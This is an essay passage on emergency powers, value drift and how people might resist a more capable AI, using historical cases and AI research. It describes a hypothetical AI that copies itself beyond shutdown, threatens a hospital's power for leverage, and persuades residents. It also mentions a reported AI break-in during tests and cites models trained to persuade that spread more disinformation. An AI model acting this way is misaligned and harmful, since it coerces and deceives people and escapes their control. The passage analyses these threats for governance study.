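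The stated aim was still to strengthen imperial rule, but Japan copied much more than weapons. In 1887 Inoue Kaoru, one of the leaders, said that Japan must "make the empire like the countries of Europe", and its people like Europeans. Several of those countries had colonies, and Japan, which had reformed to avoid foreign domination, soon took Taiwan and came to dominate Korea. Its leaders had changed their methods, and their goals had changed too if they came to want an empire for its own sake rather than as a means to independence.

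The army's success also changed who governed Japan. According to Small Wars Journal's *Easy Victories, Hard Defeats* (2025), victory over China in 1895 silenced opponents of the reforms and raised the military's prestige. Japan beat Russia ten years later but was close to exhaustion when the war ended. Problems at home had weakened both opponents, so the victories made boldness and sacrifice look more effective than they were. The cautious statesmen of the Meiji period were gone by the 1930s, when power shifted decisively to the military. Their successors pursued unlimited aims in China and attacked the United States in 1941.

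The 1889 constitution made this harder to prevent. It placed the armed forces under the emperor, and their chiefs of staff could approach him without going through the cabinet. From 1900 to 1913, and again from 1936, the army and navy ministers had to be serving officers. Either service could therefore bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. The institutions that had kept Japan independent for more than seventy years eventually led it into a war that ended in foreign occupation.

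China changed less at first but did not save what it was defending. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro, 2012) describes reforms from 1862 to 1874 that aimed to improve the army, create an arms industry and strengthen traditional Confucian government. These and later reforms helped the dynasty survive until 1911 but did not stop China's decline relative to its rivals.

Waltz's pressure towards sameness evidently works at very different speeds. Taliaferro (2006) argues in *State building for future wars* that outside threats give states a reason to emulate or innovate, but that their response also depends on how well they can extract and mobilise resources from society. This ability depends on their institutions, nationalism and ideology. A state with little of this ability may see what works but be unable to adopt it.

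Haym and Motin argue that a state's past position affects how readily it learns. China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its leaders and officials trusted methods that had served them well, while Japan's long weakness made its leaders readier to learn. They also note that the Chinese state reached much further into society than Japan's did, which makes China's failure hard to explain mainly by capacity. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng instead emphasise size, because a threat tends to centralise a small state but can pull a large one in several directions at once.

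Two countries are too few to settle which explanation is right. If Haym and Motin are right, people facing a more capable AI system might respond more like Qing China than Meiji Japan. Humans have been the most capable species on Earth for much longer than any dynasty has ruled, and may be slow to accept that they need to change.

### Whether survival can suspend moral limits

An emergency can also change what leaders allow themselves to do. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that armies must normally not attack civilians, even to avoid defeat. He allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which the danger is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the destruction or enslavement of a whole people. Leaders must also have no other way to prevent it.

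Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany in late 1940, and its bombers were its main means of attack. They were so inaccurate that cities were among the few targets they could reliably hit. Walzer thought that attacking civilians might have been justified then. The emergency passed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany was no longer close to winning, but the bombing continued without that justification, and most of the civilian deaths came in this later period.

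Walzer thought leaders who killed civilians in such an emergency were still guilty of a wrong, even if they had to do it. Some critics reject the exception altogether because they think killing innocent people is murder whatever is at stake. A rule against killing civilians may also offer little protection if it gives way when people most want to break it.

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady raised a different objection in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). Walzer usually applies the exception to states, but other groups can also face destruction, and his reasoning would seem to let them attack civilians too. Coady thought it better to give up the exception than to extend it.

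There is also the practical objection that frightened leaders can misjudge both whether the danger is great enough and whether a terrible act will prevent it. Arreguín-Toft found that bombing an opponent's population often strengthens its determination, so a leader who accepted Walzer's conditions could do wrong and gain nothing by it.

An AI system about to kill or permanently subjugate humanity would clearly meet Walzer's condition about the kind of danger. Imminence is harder to establish. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This result is a serious warning, but it does not show that catastrophe is imminent. Rendall et al. also note that people now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to.

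Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop an AI determined to thwart them only before it became superintelligent. Waiting until the danger was imminent might therefore be too late, so a last chance to act could arguably count as an emergency even if the harm would come years later. But people who act that early usually have other options, such as treaties and safety rules, and Walzer's exception does not apply while those might still work.

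Even a real AI emergency might have no clear end. Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, with governments threatening cities year after year to prevent war. If many people could build a dangerous AI system, the threat might last as long as the knowledge of how to build one.

### Watching everyone or regulating developers

Nick Bostrom considers that kind of lasting danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be one that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is unusually well protected. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few people would probably use one.

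Protection would require governments that can stop almost any individual from causing a catastrophe, and some form of global governance that can stop states from doing the same. The world now lacks both. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. Enforcing Carlsmith's limits on competition might require a comparably powerful authority.

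Bostrom did not propose introducing the tags now, and acknowledged that such a system could support a lasting tyranny. Even building it only for emergencies would be risky, because someone might turn it on for another purpose. He suggested requiring the consent of several independent parties before it could operate, and showing officials only the information they needed. These safeguards might help, but there would be no obvious time to dismantle the system, since nobody could know that there were no more civilisation-destroying technologies left to discover.

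A global authority might also lose sight of its purpose. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues, mostly by analogy, that minds and states are unified only while they act against outside resistance, and that a power with no rivals would break up into competing factions. The essay is about a single AI system that rules the world, but a world government set up to prevent one danger would face a similar problem if its departments began competing for power.

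The American bills of 2026 are much narrower. They regulate the development and release of AI systems and do not put the whole population under surveillance. None had become law by early December. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) for the first two, and on *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) for the third.

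| Proposal | What it would centralise | How it is limited |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. | Most measures would take 18 months to start, and stronger state laws would remain in force. |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. | The approval requirement applies to advanced models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. |
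| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The federal government would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. | The ban covers listed kinds of AI system, though its critics think the list is too broad. |

The ban would go furthest, and Reason argues that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Representative Greg Casar, one of the ban's sponsors, has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

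The point at which a government can intervene also matters. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about releasing models would not by itself have prevented it. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing it. They would also make the government less dependent on what developers chose to tell it. But if their findings stayed secret, Congress and the public would have to trust a small group of specialists, much as Lasswell feared.

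### Getting emergency powers to lapse

The simplest way to end an emergency arrangement is to give it an expiry date. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator, who had to step down within six months. One of the two consuls made the appointment, so the person who declared the emergency did not normally receive the powers. This worked for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar later became dictator for life. Both had loyal armies, and nobody left in office could enforce the six-month limit.

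An expiry date is also a weak limit on emergency powers if their holder can renew them. In the 1970s, a US Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared national emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have routinely renewed emergencies, and the one over Iran that began in November 1979 has lasted more than four decades.

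Expiry dates on emergency powers work better when someone other than the officials using the powers has to vote for renewal and knows how they are used. Congress gave an expiry date to a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that let investigators demand business records, and then extended it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the expanded power expire in 2020. The expiry date gave legislators repeated chances to change the law, but they made little use of them until Snowden made the bulk collection public.

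Rules on who can end an emergency matter just as much. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end one without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court invalidated that kind of provision in 1983, so Congress changed the law to require either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but the resolution failed after he vetoed it. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house.

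Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and extensions after the first need the support of 60% of its members. But during the Covid-19 pandemic the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend special powers month by month, and those powers lasted just over two years. Strict limits on one set of emergency powers may encourage leaders to use another, so the same limits need to cover every law that grants similar powers.

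Outside review can help if the reviewers are independent and hear both sides. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial was incompatible with their human rights. It could not strike down the law, but Parliament replaced it the following year. The American court that approves secret surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. That figure makes the court look more compliant than it was, because its judges often had officials change a request before approving it. But the court usually heard only from the government, with nobody arguing for the people under surveillance.

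In Friedberg's account, dividing command worked because Congress could refuse what a president wanted. Japan's command was divided too, but in a way that freed the army from civilian control. In 1931 army officers started the occupation of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, and the government could not make them withdraw. To work, the division has to give somebody else the power to stop an action, which also makes command slower. A town might accept that delay for decisions it could not reverse, and let its manager take smaller defensive steps alone.

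Concentrating power doesn't necessarily make a government more effective. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the emergency provisions of many constitutions in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022). Natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose provisions gave the executive more advantages. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. These results are correlations, and speed may matter more against an AI system, which can plan its next move, than in a natural disaster.

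An earthquake also ends at a definite time, whereas the system that runs the town's port might leave copies of itself on computers anywhere in the world, and nobody could prove that the last one was gone. If the manager's powers lasted until the town was safe, they might never end. It would be better for them to expire on a fixed date unless the council voted, by a larger majority each time, to keep them. Some councillors or outside experts would have to see the manager's evidence before each vote, because otherwise the council would know only what the manager had told it about the danger.

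## Noticing and limiting a change of goals during the contest

Expiry dates and outside review can force an emergency manager to return power, but they can't make residents want it back. The strongest claim about opposing a more capable system is that the effort changes what people want for its own sake. This could happen in at least five ways: people may come to value the means as ends, those most eager to fight may outlast everyone else, living under threat may change how people treat one another, the opponent may persuade people to change their goals, or they may change them deliberately.

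### When a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill described in *Utilitarianism* (1861) how a means can become a goal. People first want money for what it buys, but the wish to have it often becomes stronger than the wish to spend it. He thought the same was true of power and fame. He also thought people come to love virtue this way, so the change is not always for the worse.

During a contest, people get used to wanting the means of winning it. The town's manager might spend three years acquiring cameras, tax powers and loyal staff. Each gain is easy to count and brings praise, while the goal of self-government is hard to measure and seems far away. By the end, closing the office may feel like a defeat. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that something similar had happened to Germany's Social Democrats, whose officials owed their income and standing to the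 party and had become more anxious to protect it than to bring about the revolution it stood for.

People seem to value control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, let participants either make a decision themselves or hand it to a partner, and later had them value the resulting gambles with no decision attached. Participants handed over a decision only when they valued the gamble from doing so about 17% more than the gamble from keeping it. Carlsmith cites this kind of attachment to power, money and status as one reason to be suspicious when somebody seeks power in order to do good. But the experiment can't show whether years in charge strengthen the attachment, as Mill's explanation assumes.

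The town could test whether its manager still wanted self-government above all. Suppose the system agreed to leave the town's land and water alone if the manager's office closed, and the council could verify that it complied. A manager who still had that goal would accept. It also helps to appoint people who have a life outside the job to return to. George Washington gave up command of the army in December 1783, after winning the war with Britain, and went home to run his estate.

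### When the keenest competitors outlast the rest

A population's average goal can also shift without anybody changing their mind. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines rats on an island who spend part of their time making art. Once food runs short, a sect that gives up art to search for food loses fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom similarly argued that people and successors who spend resources on play, art and conversation might lose out to beings that only work and multiply, and that might not even be conscious. He thought only a world order able to coordinate everyone could reliably prevent this.

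Suppose, for example, that every group in a region earns 5% a year on what it owns. Groups that put winning first start with a tenth of the region's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, so they grow by 5% a year. The others spend three fifths of their earnings on schools, festivals and other things they enjoy, so they grow by 2%.

| Year | Share of wealth held by groups that put winning first | Share of all earnings that goes into further growth |
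|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 46% |
| 25 | 19% | 51% |
| 50 | 32% | 59% |
| 75 | 49% | 70% |
| 100 | 67% | 80% |
| 150 | 90% | 94% |

The minority becomes the majority in year 76, and every group still wants what it wanted at the start. By then the slower groups are also more than four times as rich as they were, so they have lost only relative to the others, which may not matter much to them in ordinary life. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's essays points out that population growth also adds people with different values and reduces everyone's relative power, yet few people are worse off for it. Relative wealth matters much more in a contest, where the town has to outbid its opponent for the same field.

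Growth of this kind is too slow to explain much of what happens in a five-year struggle, in which the minority's share would rise only from 10% to about 11%. AI systems could grow this way more quickly if they reinvested every month instead of every year, since 76 months is little more than six years. Defeat also changes the shares faster. Suppose a region has ninety towns with open government and ten secretive ones, and each year an AI system takes control of a quarter of the remaining open towns and a twentieth of the remaining secretive ones. After ten years, about five open towns and six secretive ones are left.

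Selection also depends on groups keeping their members. A sect whose couples each have ten children grows fivefold every generation if all the children stay, but does not grow at all if four in five leave. Human groups often lose members this way, but software that copies itself exactly does not, so the argument is stronger for AI systems than for the people opposing them.

Batu El and James Zou tested a version of this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The experiment supports only part of what Alexander and Bostrom feared, because it shows competition weakening a restraint on methods and its audiences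 were simulated.

Alexander listed four things that slow the process, which are spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he was still too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It argues that niceness would win even if people were 95% selfish. That may be true among people of similar strength who can reward each other's kindness, but it is less reassuring for a town whose opponent needs nothing from it.

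An observer could detect selection by interviewing the same people every year. If each person's answers stay the same but the group's average changes, the group's membership has changed. Towns could limit this effect by promising to defend one another, so that those with open meetings do not fall first.

### What living under threat does to people

Fear could also change people directly. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) brought together nearly twenty studies with data from more than forty countries. Most compared people who had experienced a lot of wartime violence with others in the same society who had experienced less. The more exposed people tended to join more local groups, be more active in their communities and behave more generously in experimental games, often years after the war. In northern Uganda, for example, young men whom rebels had abducted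 were more likely to vote than their peers and about twice as likely to become community leaders.

This extra generosity is good for a town that wants to govern itself, but it may not extend to outsiders. In one set of experiments, children in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone chose how to divide rewards with an anonymous partner. Those who had experienced more of a war when they were between about seven and twenty years old divided the rewards more equally, but mainly with partners from their own group. Bauer and colleagues therefore warn that the cooperation they found need not lead to wider peace.

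Later research found less favourable effects. Fiedler (2023), in *What Do We Know about How Armed Conflict Affects Social Cohesion?*, concludes that violence usually damages trust, although political participation may rise. Godefroidt (2023) combined 325 studies in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* and found more hostility towards outsiders and more support for leaders after attacks, though the effects were often modest and varied between countries. *War increases religiosity* (Henrich, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to showing a lasting change of values. Among 1,709 people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan, those with more experience of war were more likely to belong to religious groups and take part in rituals years later.

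Most of these studies measure what people do, so their results don't always distinguish a new goal from a new way of pursuing an old one. For example, someone may go to church more because the church hands out food. People who experienced more violence may also have differed from their neighbours beforehand, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

A threat from an AI system might unite people who would otherwise have fought each other. It could also create new outsiders, such as the families who sold their land to the port. If residents began to support rules that hurt those families without hurting the system, that would be a sign that the town's goals had changed. Keeping the families on juries and committees during the contest might help, as might publishing how each emergency rule burdens anyone other than the system.

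### When the opponent changes people's minds

Persuasion was described earlier as one way strategy stealing can fail. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) has since measured how strong it is, in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view. They rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

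Conversations with two of OpenAI's models moved people 41% and 52% further than a written message of about 200 words. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of settings, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first.

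Experiments on real elections found smaller but still substantial effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that supported one of the candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about ten points. The models in both papers are much less capable than those of late 2026, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size mattered less than how people trained and instructed it.

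Views about policy also differ from goals. Someone who comes to believe that rent controls fail may still want the same things for tenants. Neither paper shows that a chatbot can make people stop caring about self-government. But a system that talked to every household for years would have far more chances to persuade people than a model that had about ten minutes, and it could work towards that larger change through many small changes of belief.

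The town could check for this by drawing lots to decide which half of the council deals with the system, and keeping the other half away from it and its messages. If the two halves began to want different things, contact with the system would be the likely cause. The council could also wait a month between hearing the system's case and voting on it, since more than half of the measured effect had faded by then. This would help less if the system kept talking to councillors in the meantime.

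### Changing one's own goals on purpose

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight more believable. A party can similarly commit itself by changing its own preferences. If residents came to see selling any land as shameful, the system would have less reason to keep raising its offers.

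*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post about advanced AI systems that can make believable promises, counts changes to an agent's own values as a form of commitment. It also shows how commitments can make a deal impossible. If one side has locked in a demand for 50% of something and the other a demand for 70%, they can't agree, and each does whatever it said it would do if talks failed. A conditional commitment is safer. For example, an agent could refuse to accept less than half unless it could prove something specific about how the other side would respond. The town could write a rule like this into its charter without changing its values by teaching its children to be ashamed of selling land.

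*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) explains a proposal called a surrogate goal. An agent that expects threats against something it values adds a new goal of little real importance, and responds to threats against the new goal just as it would have responded to threats against what it already valued. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Somebody who wants to extort money from the agent can then threaten to make the sphere, and if they carry out the threat, the damage is trivial.

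Suppose the port system threatens to cut power to the town's hospital unless the town pays, and follows through on one threat in ten. If a power cut does 100 units of harm, each threat does 10 on average, on top of whatever the town pays. The town could instead appoint an AI negotiator trained to treat damage to an ugly statue as seriously as a power cut at the hospital. The negotiator might pay slightly more to protect the statue, which gives the system a reason to threaten the statue instead. The town then pays about the same as before, but when the system carries out a threat, the town loses a statue rather than power at its hospital.

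This works only if the opponent believes the new goal is real and finds it no harder to attack than the original. Residents can't choose to love a statue, so the idea suits AI representatives better than people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists training a system to have a surrogate goal among the abilities AI systems might develop, but nobody has yet shown that it works against a capable opponent.

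Surrogate goals don't count as value drift, because the party chooses them in advance and knows why. They could still become a problem if, for example, a negotiator who had adopted the goal of protecting a statue kept spending money to guard it after the contest. A record of the goal's purpose and when it should end would make this easy to notice.

### Does wanting control make people like what they fear?

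All five explanations are about what happens during a contest. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI's opponents already resemble what they fear before the contest begins. His ten essays examine ideas he associates mainly with Yudkowsky. On this view, neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good, so the future will be good only if somebody with the right values steers it. This makes it natural to want more and more control.

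Carlsmith writes that, in a simplified version of this picture, any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek power by default. On this view, people may call an AI system greedy, but they want the same power for themselves, and their real complaint is that it would use the power for something else. He gives the example of Alexander, who wanted to put a "Gardener over the entire universe" to stop competition from eroding everything people value. Alexander knew that one ruler with complete control might become another Stalin.

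Distrust of an AI can also grow into distrust of people. One argument for fearing AI is that even slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless future if something powerful enough pursued them. Carlsmith points out that people's values differ too, and that some of his friends would be happy with futures Yudkowsky considers empty. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would leave each person unable to trust anyone else with power, or even their own future self, whose values might have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith acknowledges that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, but thinks the argument's assumptions push people towards it. A town manager might similarly come to distrust first the port system, then the neighbouring councils and finally the town's own voters.

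Carlsmith answers that the problem comes from imagining anyone at all with total power. People have never shared one set of values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep any of them from taking total power, so they don't have to rely on how their neighbours would use it. Good people need enough power to protect themselves, but they don't need to rule everyone else.

The essays show where certain ideas lead, not what happens to people who fight. Carlsmith warns readers not to mistake a philosophical mood for a prediction. Bostrom's instrumental goals would also produce some of the resemblance Carlsmith describes anyway, since almost everyone in a contest has some use for power.

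Carlsmith argues in a note to one of the essays that many of people's values are about who may hold what power, so taking power to protect those values can immediately violate them. He imagines someone who sees their mother drowning and asks a genie what to do, but she drowns before the genie answers. Someone who takes over the world to find out whether they should have done so may likewise learn the answer too late.

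### Control for a limited purpose

Wanting enough control for a particular purpose is arguably very different from wanting as much as possible. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates three things that people tend to lump together: defending your own boundaries, competing for resources while everyone's boundaries are secure, and attacking others to get what you want. He imagines a law-abiding group of paperclip hobbyists who gradually come to own most of the economy through honest work. He would consider it a terrible waste if nearly all the future's resources became paperclips, but he doesn't think this would justify treating the group like an invading army.

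The system has mostly been buying land and water rights from willing sellers, which looks more like competition than invasion. Nobody can switch it off, which is a reason for worry but not yet an attack. The council may outbid it, pass general laws on ownership or ask residents not to sell. Carlsmith's distinction gives the council much less excuse for sabotage or emergency rule, unless the system starts breaking the rules or the town has good evidence that it will.

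A limited purpose also gives people less reason to gamble. Suppose the town gets 95% of what it wants by running its own affairs, and would get 100% by ruling the whole region. If a bid for the region has a 10% chance of ending in ruin, it would get the town 90% of what it wants on average, so the town does better to stay at home. A system whose goal is ever more traffic, and which has a hundredth of the traffic it could have, would take the same gamble. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that agents have less to gain from power if extra resources soon stop being useful to them, or if they care only about a fixed period.

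But Carlsmith notes that an agent with limited goals can create successors that lack those limits. The town might do this by telling a defence system to keep the town completely safe, which would require controlling everyone who might ever build a dangerous machine. A purpose limits people only if they specify where it applies, when it ends and how much danger they will accept.

### Changes that people would welcome

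Some changes of goal are improvements. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously, mostly because of competition, chance and new technology, and would keep changing without AI. He concludes that people who fear AI systems with different values should also fear their own descendants, or worry less about both. Carlsmith thinks Hanson exaggerates how horrified earlier people would be if they fully understood the present, but agrees that trying to fix the values of future people in advance should make anyone uneasy.

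Carlsmith uses the same standard as the before-and-after test, which is whether the earlier people would have approved of the change if they had understood the reasons for it. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a full explanation would have convinced him that he was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

The same question helps distinguish learning from drift in the town. Residents might at first want all decisions to go through the council, but learn during the contest that neighbourhood committees run the wells better. Their earlier selves would probably approve of this change after seeing the evidence, but would be less likely to approve of giving up on elections out of fatigue and fear.

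This test can't always give a definite answer, because different explanations, or a different order, might lead the same person to different conclusions. Being persuaded also doesn't show that someone has learned anything. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), a model tried to influence people taking a quiz. Their accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and fell by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Residents would have more reason to trust a change of mind if it survived the best case against it, made by someone who gained nothing either way.

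### Signs an observer could check

People in a contest are badly placed to judge their own goals, so the evidence has to be something an outsider could look up.

| Sign | What to compare | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aims expand after a victory | The written aims before and after | Success made an old wish affordable |
| Spending stays high when the threat falls | The contest's share of the budget, and an independent count of attacks | The opponent is hiding, or contracts have years to run |
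| Leaders refuse terms that meet the original aims | The offer and the original list | They can't trust the other side to keep the deal |
| More people count as enemies | Whom the emergency rules affected each year | Some of them really did help the opponent |
| Those with most contact change most | Their views and those of people with no contact | They learned something the others don't know |

The Korean War shows how hard the first sign can be to interpret. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations called on its members to help repel the attack. After a successful landing at Inchon in September, the General Assembly backed steps towards a unified Korea, and UN forces advanced deep into the North. China then intervened and drove them back, and the war ended in 1953 with a border close to the original one. American leaders may have started to want more because they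 were winning. But the United Nations had supported a united Korea since 1947, so American leaders may only have thought that they could now achieve this existing goal.

New aims can also be adopted openly. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After the Salk vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. Its staff had an obvious interest in carrying on, but its donors knew about the change and could stop giving. Most residents had less power than that over a manager with emergency powers.

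Spending is easier to check, and it sometimes falls when the threat does. American military spending fell from about 6% of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Four decades of rivalry had evidently not made the country want military strength at any price. To apply this test, the town would have to decide how to measure the threat before the contest began, and assign the measuring to someone whose salary did not depend on the result.
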